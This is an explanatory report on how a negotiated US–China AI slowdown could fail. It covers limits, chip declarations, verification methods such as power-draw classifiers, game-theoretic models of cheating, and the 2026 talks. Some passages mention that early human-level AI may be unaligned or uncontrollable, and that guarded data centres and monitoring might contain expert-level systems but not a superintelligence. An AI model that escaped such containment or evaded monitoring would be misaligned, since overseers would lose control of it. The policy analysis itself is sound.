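# How a negotiated US–China AI slowdown could fail, and how to guard against it

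## What a negotiated slowdown involves and where US–China talks stand

A negotiated AI slowdown is a proposed agreement between the United States and China to limit how fast the most capable AI systems advance. If it allowed no advance at all, it would be a pause. No such agreement exists. During 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, to open a channel for reporting serious incidents and to keep people involved in major military decisions. None of these commitments limits development. Researchers outside government have drafted terms for a slowdown, including numerical limits, inspections and penalties.

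### Terms and motives

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. Developers train these systems by running a vast number of arithmetic operations over data to set the model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine what it does. Engineers count these operations in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that carry them out, and analysts often measure it in H100s, a standard Nvidia chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

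Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it. The Trump administration, however, uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so an official "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is a dialogue about AI in general.

An intelligence explosion is the very fast progress that would follow if AI systems did most AI research themselves, because better systems would do better research and so produce better systems sooner. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, think this loop could lead to substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. They cite independent experts whose median dates for the automation of AI research run from 2028 to 2033. They think nobody yet knows how to align an AI system, or make it reliably pursue what people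 intend, and they fear that a fast loop would leave no time to learn. They expect a halt to help with other dangers too, including mass unemployment, AI-assisted biological weapons and extreme concentrations of power.

People who hold this view mostly want restraint to be mutual because pausing alone would gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, it would last until the next closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. Each developer can therefore believe that the race is dangerous and still continue, because withdrawing alone would change little. Alexander (2026) argues in *Introducing Plan A* that China has an additional motive for mutual restraint, since it is behind and an enforced tie is better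 than losing.

Many informed people reject the case for a slowdown. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported a median expert date of 2050 for human-level AI, using a demanding definition and counting only outcomes where it arrives this century. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert underestimates progress. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, does not think today's language models are a viable path to human-level intelligence. Others accept that progress is fast but object to slowing it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that the lead of American laboratories is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Alexander supports a slowdown but concedes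 that holding back technology has historically been one of the worst bets a society can make, prolonging poverty and preventable death. A government that shares these doubts has little reason to make concessions for a deal, and it may also develop them after signing one.

### The five parts of a deal

Any negotiated slowdown needs a limit, a declaration of what each side has, a means of verification, a response to violations and a way to end. The ways it could fail fall fairly well into the same five categories.

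The limit has to apply to something outsiders can measure. Negotiators could cap the number of computing operations (FLOP) used in a training run, or test finished models and cap their capabilities. A cap on FLOP is easier to measure but becomes outdated sooner. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. If that trend continued, a model trained at the cap three years after signing would match one that needed 27 times the cap at signing. A slowdown could therefore fail because technical progress outpaces its limit. Equal limits can also be unfair because they preserve any lead one party already has, and a limit by itself does not restrain countries and developers that never signed.

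Each party then has to report how many chips it owns and where they are. Its declared sites are the data centres it reports and opens to checks. Any chips or data centres it doesn't report could be used for a covert project, meaning AI development hidden from the other side in breach of the agreement.

Verification means checking the declared sites. It is hard because the same chips can train a new model or run a finished one for customers (inference), and the two look much alike from outside the building. A party could cheat by doing forbidden training at a declared site and labeling it permitted work. Most proposals address this with some mix of auditors and monitoring devices.

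Evidence of a violation is of little use unless the parties have already agreed how to respond to it. A breakout is a secret or open breach of the limits, meant to gain a lead before the other side can respond. The response window is the time the other side has to notice the breach and act before it loses its position. A slow response lets the breakout succeed, but a hasty one may wreck the agreement over a faulty sensor or a misread power bill. Disputes and false alarms therefore also count as failures.

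The last part of a deal covers how it ends. Relaxation conditions are terms, agreed in advance, for loosening the limits, and an exit clause sets out how a party may leave and how much notice it must give. Without relaxation conditions, a deal lasts until one government no longer wants it. The risks at this stage are political reversal and its aftermath, because a deal that collapses after years of data-centre construction could restart the race with far more compute than before.

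All five parts would also depend on a handful of leaders, officials and companies, any of whom could change their minds or lose their posts.

### Three proposals

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario of a verified US–China deal. The group says the scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. The MIRI researchers' draft agreement of November 2025 would impose a longer and stricter halt. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), makes a much smaller proposal, with no limit on development.

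| | Plan A | MIRI draft agreement | IAPS dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | A ceiling on capability that both countries raise at the same rate, then a pause | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP; approval and monitoring from 10²² FLOP; a ban on some research | None |
| Declaration | Shared knowledge of where existing chips are; joint control over new ones | A search for existing chips by intelligence and law-enforcement agencies; tracking of new ones | Routine exchange of information on risks, incidents and domestic rules |
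| Checking | Mutual audits of licensed data centres | Inspectors with physical access to chips; interviews with researchers; whistleblowers | None |
| Response | The ability of each side to destroy the other's newer data centres | Diplomatic pressure, then sanctions, then disruption of the project | Notification, then joint review after an incident |
| Ending | Around 2040, once AI systems are demonstrably aligned | When alignment research has a years-long record of success and other conditions hold | No end point |

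In Plan A, the two governments make their deal in 2029, when an intelligence explosion is in sight and neither can slow down alone. They first take control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because few companies design AI chips and few factories can make them. They trace existing chips through customer records and through the size and power demand of large data centres. Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text but speaks only for himself, reports the group's estimate that this tracing would find 98.5 percent of existing chips. All of those chips go to licensed data centres that the other side may audit, with monitoring technology that would take engineers one or two years to get ready.

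From the early 2030s, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek then keep training and selling models under supervision, while the two governments jointly raise the limit on capabilities. In 2035 they pause at roughly the level of top human experts, for two reasons. Systems at that level may be similar enough to today's for current safety techniques to work, and if those techniques fail, guarded data centres and constant monitoring should still contain the systems, though they would not contain a superintelligence. Huge numbers of these AI experts then work on alignment, and the move to superintelligence begins around 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence arrives in 2030 in the same scenario.

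The AI Futures Project doubts that a deal could survive a longer delay, so it does not ask for one. Arms-control agreements tend to collapse within decades, hidden chips become more dangerous the longer a covert project can run, and better hardware and algorithms would eventually let a university laboratory carry out dangerous training. The group puts the odds of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20 percent. The scenario deliberately assumes that the US government has unusual foresight, while other governments follow their own interests and try to evade the rules when that benefits them.

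The MIRI draft sets low thresholds for training runs, requiring approval above 10²² FLOP and prohibiting runs above 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the upper limit. The draft would also cap unmonitored clusters at the computing power of sixteen H100s, which cost about half a million dollars in 2025. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. At 40 percent of that speed, sixteen would take about eighteen days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. An unmonitored cluster could therefore complete a run that requires approval, but a prohibited run would take years, assuming algorithms did not improve.

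Scher and colleagues would also keep algorithms from advancing by prohibiting research that leads toward superintelligence or undermines verification. They call this controversial and normally a bad idea, but believe it is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the work. A council of the United States and China, open to other members later, would govern the arrangement, potentially for decades. The drawbacks they list include lost benefits from AI, the end of the American lead, leaks of sensitive information through inspection, and powers that a government could abuse. They also say that the political will for the arrangement does not exist.

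The two plans differ on whether strong AI systems can safely help solve alignment. Plan A depends on their help. Scher and colleagues call reliance on automated alignment research an irresponsible gamble, because the first human-level systems may be neither aligned nor controllable, and systems capable enough to solve the problem may be too dangerous to build. On that view, the mid-2030s pause comes too late. The disagreement is not entirely fixed, since the AI Futures Project includes a longer halt, Plan S, among its alternatives and has said in reply to critics that it might even be the better plan. In practice, the two groups make different guesses about whether containment of expert-level AI would fail before the two rival governments lost patience with a halt.

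IAPS asks for much less. It proposes a dialogue in which the two governments would agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange information routinely, set up procedures for notifying each other and review incidents afterwards. The think tank argues from precedent that they can sustain talks when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both see some use in attending. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar case for practical cooperation alongside competition. Such a dialogue would require little of either government and be hard to cheat on, mainly because neither has to give anything up. It could also be a first step, since the MIRI draft has a staged version that opens with confidence-building and transparency, where an exchange of this sort would fit.

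### The talks of 2026

The US and China last held a government dialogue on AI in May 2024, as Xiao notes. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Official contact on AI had lapsed before this year, but it resumed when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said on 19 May that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

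Little happened in public until September. Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* recounts that early that month Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, met China's science and technology minister, Yin Hejun, on the sidelines of a G20 meeting in North Carolina, where both countries signed principles on emerging technologies. Meanwhile, the pressure for restraint was coming from inside the industry. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. He committed Anthropic to the evaluators whether or not other companies did the same. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match that commitment. NDTV reported in September that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had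 quit Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill all humans. On 5 October, current and recently departed laboratory staff took their concerns to a New York City Council hearing.

By the end of Xi's state visit to Washington on 25 September, the two governments had set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The governments also use different names for the dialogue. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's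 foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but continued to use its own.

Trump did not present any of this as a step toward slowing down. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. On 26 September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Three days later, when he and six technology executives signed a voluntary White House accord on companies' internal controls, he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

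In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he added that the competition would continue. Six days after the speech, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

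Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. By Bessent's account, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. Xinhua reported more generally that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* observed that the Chinese foreign ministry's account named no specific limits on military systems, and that the US administration did not explain whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The understanding concerns the use of AI in war and does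 not restrict what either country builds.

On 20 November, back in Washington, Trump told reporters that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail on what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump had previously argued that regulation would help China win, so the remark is a change, and it is the closest either leader has come to discussing a joint limit. Of the five parts of a deal, the year's diplomacy has produced only part of one, a line for reporting incidents. The two governments have published no limit, declared no data centres to each other and arranged no inspections.

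The chip dispute has continued during the talks. China's Commerce Ministry said the November restrictions violated understandings between the two leaders and warned of countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals that chipmakers need. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* describes the extension as a decision to preserve the trade truce for now. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida. Britain takes over the G20 presidency there, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to have an international AI safety "pact" ready for the Manchester summit in November 2027. He would need American and Chinese consent, and is expected to begin with private conversations, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays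 a Politico report.

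## Why each side is tempted to cheat, and how much monitoring deters it

Once two countries agree to slow AI development, each can gain by secretly going ahead while the other complies. Monitoring deters this if the risk of being caught makes cheating a worse choice than complying, which may require a chance of detection well below 100%. Both countries must also find the monitoring worth its cost. Economist Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models both requirements for a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. In its main example, the monitoring is affordable at first, but its cost rises as the pause goes on and after about nineteen months exceeds what either country would pay.

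### The four outcomes

At each review date in the model, each government decides whether to keep pausing or to advance. The first number in each cell below is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If the follower pauses, the leader gets a payoff of 2.5 by pausing too and 3.2 by advancing. If the follower advances, the leader gets 0.6 by pausing and 1.0 by advancing. The leader does better by advancing in both cases, and the follower faces the same payoffs. Without monitoring, the two countries are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, where both advance and get 1.0 each, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if both paused.

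Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and full strategic control is worth another 4, which the two countries split evenly if they both pause or both race. A catastrophe wipes out all of this value. Its probability is 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. Breaking out of a mutual pause doubles the risk of catastrophe but gives the cheat full control if the other country does not respond, so its payoff rises from 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

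### How much monitoring is enough, and how much is too much

In the model, checks would produce an average of m findings a month against a secret program, arriving at random. If the response window is w months, the chance that no finding arrives in time is e^(−mw). If one does arrive in time, the other country restarts its own program and the cheating country ends up in a race. Otherwise, the cheating country keeps the full gain from the breakout.

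Let C be the payoff from mutual restraint, T the payoff from an unanswered breakout and R the payoff from a race. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R ≤ C,

which rearranges to

m ≥ ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w.

The logarithm measures how tempting a breakout is, which in the example is ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader, so the leader has 12 months to detect a breakout and respond. To deter one, monitoring must therefore have a detection rate of at least 0.383/12, or about 0.032 per month.

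The second requirement is consent. Each country pays for monitoring in proportion to its rate, at a cost of η per unit, and will sign only if what remains is at least as good as racing. This gives a ceiling:

m ≤ (C − R) / η.

Gan sets η at 27, so the ceiling is 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. Any rate between 0.032 and 0.056 deters cheating and leaves both countries better off than a race would. Gan calls cooperation "supportable" as long as such a rate exists.

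Deterrence in this sense is a low standard. At 0.032 findings a month, the average wait for a finding is 31 months, and the chance of one within the 12-month window is 32 percent, so a breakout would still succeed about 68 percent of the time. The country is deterred because success would leave it only 0.7 better off than if it hadn't tried, while failure would leave it 1.5 worse off.

A defence ministry would probably want better odds than that. To hold the chance of a successful breakout to 10 percent, the formula requires 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the ceiling. Even at the ceiling, about 51 percent of breakouts would succeed. The monitoring that these two countries would agree to can therefore make cheating unprofitable without making it likely to fail. It would do little to deter a government that values dominance more than its rival supposed, or one that likes to gamble.

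Deterrence also depends on a believable threat to resume development. After a finding of cheating, the compliant country must prefer a dangerous race to waiting while its rival pulls ahead, as it does in the example, by 1.0 to 0.6. More generally, the strategic value it would recover must outweigh the cost of restarting and the added risk of catastrophe.

### Why the response window shrinks

The follower takes 12 months to catch up, twice its six-month lag, because much of its progress comes from diffusion, Gan's term for the spread of knowledge from the leading country's work to the follower's. In the simplest version of the model, the follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, a, while diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap. If the gap is G when the leader halts, the follower catches up after ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months. In the main example, diffusion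 supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at first. It fades as the follower has less left to learn from the halted leader, so the last stretch depends on the follower's own slower research.

Research speeds up as compute grows. In the example, compute doubles every six months, whether or not there is a pause. Quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of research, so the pace doubles once a year. During a pause that both sides respect, neither country's best model improves and the gap between them stays the same. But a secret program that starts a year into the pause begins with more compute than one that starts on the first day, so it catches up sooner, in 8.6 months. One that starts two years into the pause needs only 5.7 months.

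As the window shrinks, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout rises in inverse proportion. At month 18 it is 0.054 findings a month, just under the ceiling, and a country that complies and pays its share gets 1.04, hardly more than the 1.0 it would get from racing. At month 24 the requirement is 0.067, and a country that complies gets only 0.70. Inspectors could still deter a breakout, but both countries would rather race than pay for them. The requirement reaches the ceiling when the window is 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months. Gan calls this the critical window, and the example reaches it at month 18.9.

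Negotiators could easily miss this because the gap they can see does not change. Suppose they require inspectors to find any violation within a year, which suits the 12-month window at signing. If the follower starts a secret program at month 12 and inspectors find it ten months later, the inspectors have met the standard, but the follower has already been ahead of the leader for more than a month.

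Gan presents the model as a test that Plan A's five-year pause has to pass, but the example does not settle whether it would. The modelled pause lasts 36 months and starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, well below the expert level at which Plan A would stop. The date of month 18.9 therefore doesn't carry over to Plan A, which still needs its monitoring to remain worthwhile as hardware accumulates.

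### What moves the date

Gan varies the assumptions one at a time.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
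| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
| The leader would take 55 percent of control in a race | 10.8 |

Cheaper monitoring lets cooperation last longer. At half the cost, it lasts until month 31.8 of the 36-month pause, when so little time remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a breakout could succeed. The response to cheating also has to be fast, because a two-month delay in restarting shortens the window by two months and the agreement by eight.

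Matched safety research deters cheating by changing the payoffs. The follower would have to do as much safety research as the leader, and the two countries would verify this along with the pause. In the paper's simulation of a 36-month pause, this cuts the probability of catastrophe by about a third. Applying the same cut to the game lowers the risk under mutual restraint from 10 to 6.8 percent and raises the payoff from 2.5 to 2.6. A breakout becomes no safer, because the commitment ends when the agreement does, so both countries have more to lose by cheating and would pay more to prevent it. The critical window falls to 5.4 months, which keeps cooperation supportable until month 25.5. The extra checks would add to the cost of monitoring, and the gain disappears if they raise the unit cost by more than 27 percent.

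The outlook is worse when the two countries are more alike. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, and so relies on its own research instead of diffusion, catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Because 4.4 months is below the critical window, no agreement could start at the original monitoring cost, but one could at half that cost. If China closed the compute gap, the cost of monitoring would therefore determine whether a deal was possible at all, rather than only how long it lasted, as in the main example.

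### How far to trust the model

The payoffs are invented, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values given to survival and control. The result is also sensitive to the assumed risks of catastrophe. In the paper's simulation of AI development, a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe and a 36-month mutual pause carries 2.3 percent. With those figures in the game, the leader would rather keep waiting than answer a breakout with a race, so its threat to race is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race survivable enough, and cooperation can then be sustained until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk, the threat is credible from the first day, but cooperation is worth so little that it lasts only until month 0.1. Governments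 that are very afraid of a race may therefore be unable to threaten one credibly, while those that are less afraid may see too little reason to pay for inspectors.

Some researchers dispute that cheating is tempting, because they think mutual restraint has the higher payoff. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race makes strategic sense only if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that war and loss of control are most likely in that same case. They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers restraint as long as it expects the other to hold back. Gan's formula supports the same conclusion if a lone breakout carries more than a 34 percent chance of catastrophe, instead of the assumed 20 percent. Above that threshold, a breakout has a lower expected payoff than mutual restraint even without monitoring.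 Monitoring would then have to reassure each side that the other was holding back, which is easier than deterring a rival that wants to cheat.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when a race turns into a trust dilemma. The preprint is not neutral, since two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. In the model, a state either pauses or races with a 15 percent risk of disaster. Its choice depends mainly on how bad it thinks losing control would be, compared with the benefit of winning safely. When two states are evenly matched in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty, a state will pause if its rival does, provided it thinks losing control would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If the leader would win nine times in ten, the follower's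 threshold rises to about 3.7, because the follower has less to lose by gambling. Roussel and colleagues call the result, in which the leader pauses and the follower races, "Subversion". They take expert statements, opinion polls and new safety institutes as signs that governments increasingly fear a loss of control. That evidence runs only to 2025, and a government can set up a safety institute without fearing a loss of control more than it values winning.

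*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organisation RAND, includes both readings in one model, along with states' beliefs about costs and timelines. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also for RAND, adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. Which game the two governments are playing depends on what their leaders believe, which inspectors can't observe. A negotiator would be prudent to assume the prisoner's dilemma, because monitoring strong enough to deter a government tempted to cheat would also reassure one that fears its rival will cheat.

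Gan calculates how long the follower would need to catch up, but also assumes a 12-month window for a breakout by the leader. If the leader's secret program also gained from growing compute, and 12 months' worth of full-speed progress were enough for victory, the last supportable month would fall from 18.9 to 12.4. The model also treats being overtaken as decisive. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first, at month 39.6. A Chinese government that cared only about who finished first would therefore have no reason to attempt this breakout, but it might try if it could use a temporary lead, perhaps in a military crisis.

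Several of the technical inputs, including the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time, are judgments by the AI Futures Project, which advocates Plan A. Doubling one of these inputs, the time that full-speed development takes, from 18 to 36 months moves the last supportable month only from 18.9 to 19.1. The growth rate of compute has a much larger effect, and compute may not keep doubling every six months. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* projects that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute will add about a year to the time needed to build the next. With slower growth, the window would shrink more slowly and the agreement would last longer.

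The model also simplifies by covering a single round. A country that cheats is committed to cheating until the end, and nobody renews or renegotiates the deal. Real governments would meet again, and the prospect of future cooperation could make them more willing to comply. But the model also assumes that every finding is true and public. False alarms, or evidence that one side can't reveal without exposing a spy, would make deterrence harder.

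The model's cost of monitoring also includes only the resources used, not the secrets that inspections might leak. Gan acknowledges this and cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the transparency it requires can itself threaten security. If the security loss were as large as the resource cost, the total cost of monitoring would double, and no agreement would be possible in the main example.

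Even when a suitable monitoring rate exists, both countries racing remains an equilibrium, because a country that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too, whatever the inspectors do. The model therefore shows when both countries could keep an agreement but does not predict that they would.

### How verification limits a cheat's lead

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on hardware-enabled guarantees, reach a more hopeful conclusion with a simpler model. The guarantees would come from a tamper-resistant processor attached to an AI chip, which could prove what the chip had been used for or stop it from doing forbidden work. In their model a country that breaks the agreement starts a race, and it gains only if moving first improves its odds of winning. Mutual restraint is worth 1, while losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. Cheating doesn't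 pay if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1,

where U(W) is the value of winning, P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and P(W | D) is the chance that the first to defect wins. If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, a country has to be at least 74 percent confident of winning before cheating makes sense. Aarne and Petrie think quick detection would keep the chance much closer to 50 percent, because the other side would start racing before the cheat had built much of a lead.

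The threshold is sensitive to the model's assumptions. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, it drops to 56 percent, a chance of winning that a modest head start might provide. Aarne and Petrie also concede that states would probably rather lose to a rival than perish, and that allowing for this makes cheating somewhat more tempting in some cases. Their model also leaves out time. As compute grows, a cheat can make more progress before the same inspectors catch it, so its chance of winning should gradually rise during a long pause. Gan's declining window measures this effect, which means a threshold that seems high enough to deter cheating at signing may not be high enough later.

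Aarne and Petrie compare chips that only report what they do with chips that enforce the rules themselves. If chips enforce the rules, a country that secretly found a way around them could race ahead while its rival's chips were still locked. A country whose chips only report can restart as soon as it learns of a violation, so a cheat gains less by moving first. In Gan's terms, locked chips delay the response, and a two-month delay shortens the agreement by eight months. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable. The drawback is that both countries would keep large amounts of unrestricted compute, which they could use in a sudden and dangerous race if the agreement failed.

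### Terms that would help

The models favor fast detection over exhaustive detection, because a finding is useful only if the other side can still act on it. Negotiators should therefore judge inspectors by how quickly they would find a serious program, even if they would miss a few small violations. Negotiators should also prepare the response in advance. A 1989 US government assessment of nuclear verification, which Gan cites, distinguished between collecting information, judging the strategic significance of cheating, and having countermeasures ready in time. However, frequent checks are more intrusive, and a government that keeps a program ready to restart may look as though it is preparing to cheat.

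Because the window for detection shrinks, the agreement also needs scheduled reviews that tighten the standard for detection. For example, the parties could recalculate the follower's catch-up time every six months and increase monitoring before the existing rate stops deterring cheating. If they could not increase it enough, they could bring forward the scheduled restart. This would give up part of the pause, but an early restart that both sides expect is safer than one that begins when one side accuses the other of cheating.

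Negotiators could instead write the window into the treaty. *AI breakout time*, a proposal posted on LessWrong in September 2026, is modeled on the Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. The proposal would cap AI capability low enough that a skilled, well-funded team would need an estimated two to three years to get from permitted systems to dangerous ones. That estimate could easily be wrong, so the extra time is meant to keep the true figure at a year or more. According to the proposal, AI may be only one or two years from fully automating its own improvement, so a window that long would mean deleting some of today's best models, including GPT-6.

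In Gan's model, the catch-up time falls only because the follower's research capacity keeps growing. Limiting the growth of compute would address that cause, and if research capacity stopped growing, the catch-up time would stop falling. Both countries would have less computing power than they want for ordinary customers, but they would also have less hardware to race with if the deal collapsed years later.

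Verified safety research requires less sacrifice, because both countries benefit from it even if they trust each other completely. Inspectors could check a laboratory's safety work on the same visit in which they confirm that it has stopped capability research, which would limit the added cost. They would need a way to tell the two kinds of research apart, or a laboratory could label forbidden work as safety research and use the inspections as cover.

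## Checking what declared data centres do

Gan's model treats monitoring as a rate of findings that two governments can buy. In practice, inspectors would have to make those findings at data centres that hold thousands of chips and some of the most valuable secrets in either country. They could start counting chips and interviewing staff almost immediately. Equipment that shows what the chips are doing without exposing the secrets is mostly still at the design or lab-testing stage, and researchers disagree about whether a deal has to wait for it.

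In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list four things inspectors must establish: that the operator did the work it declared, that this work followed the rules, that the declared sites did nothing else, and that the country has no hidden sites. A cheat will look for the weakest check, so the system is only about as reliable as that check. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks: security features built into chips, taps on network cables, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence gathering. These layers cover only projects that use thousands of chips for months. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), such schemes focus on compute because outsiders can detect and measure large computing facilities, whereas data and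 algorithms are easy to copy.

| Check | What it can show | What it cannot show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count by inspectors | How many chips a site holds and whether they stay there | What the chips are doing | Available now |
| Power measurement | Whether a chip's activity resembles the declared work | Which model the chip is running | Laboratory tests on single chips |
| Network taps | What data entered and left | Work whose results stay inside | Detailed designs and a pilot in progress |
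| Re-running samples | Whether a recorded output came from the declared model and input | Work that nobody recorded | Feasible for inference; harder for training |
| Processors attached to chips | What each chip has done, in detail | Anything, if someone has compromised the processor | Needs development |
| Auditors inside companies | What staff are working on and why | Work kept out of the systems they can see | Small voluntary versions in the United States |
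| Interviews and whistleblowers | Violations of any kind | Violations known only to a few loyal people | Available now, with uncertain results |

### Counting chips and measuring their power

The first step is an inventory of the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey from MIRI, describes a low-tech version in which the operator reports its chips, and foreign inspectors then visit, count them and install cameras to confirm that none leave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as deployable today, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous.

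Chips could also help to prove where they are. A chip would reply to servers at known locations, and the delay would show the farthest it could be from each one. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as new to export control but possible with existing technology. The method depends on a secret key inside the chip, and Scher and Thiergart think chips would need better protection against tampering before inspectors could rely on it.

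Inspectors may need to visit many fairly small sites as well as the largest ones. Developers are getting better at distributed training, in which several data centres work on one model, so a site with 5,000 chips could contribute to a prohibited run.

An inventory of chips doesn't show whether they are training a model or serving customers. Scher and Thiergart doubted that power measurements could show this if a government was trying to hide it, but thought temporary access to the operator's code might help. Experiments in 2026 have been more encouraging. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp measured the electric current drawn by an AI chip and taught a classifier to recognise training. It was 97 percent accurate on families of models it had not seen. When training was disguised in one unfamiliar way, detection fell to between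 48 and 88 percent, but a second test raised it to at least 98 percent.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a detector using only recordings of permitted work. It flags anything that looks different, so nobody has to anticipate every disguise. A sensor clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip sat idle, answered queries or trained a small model. The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

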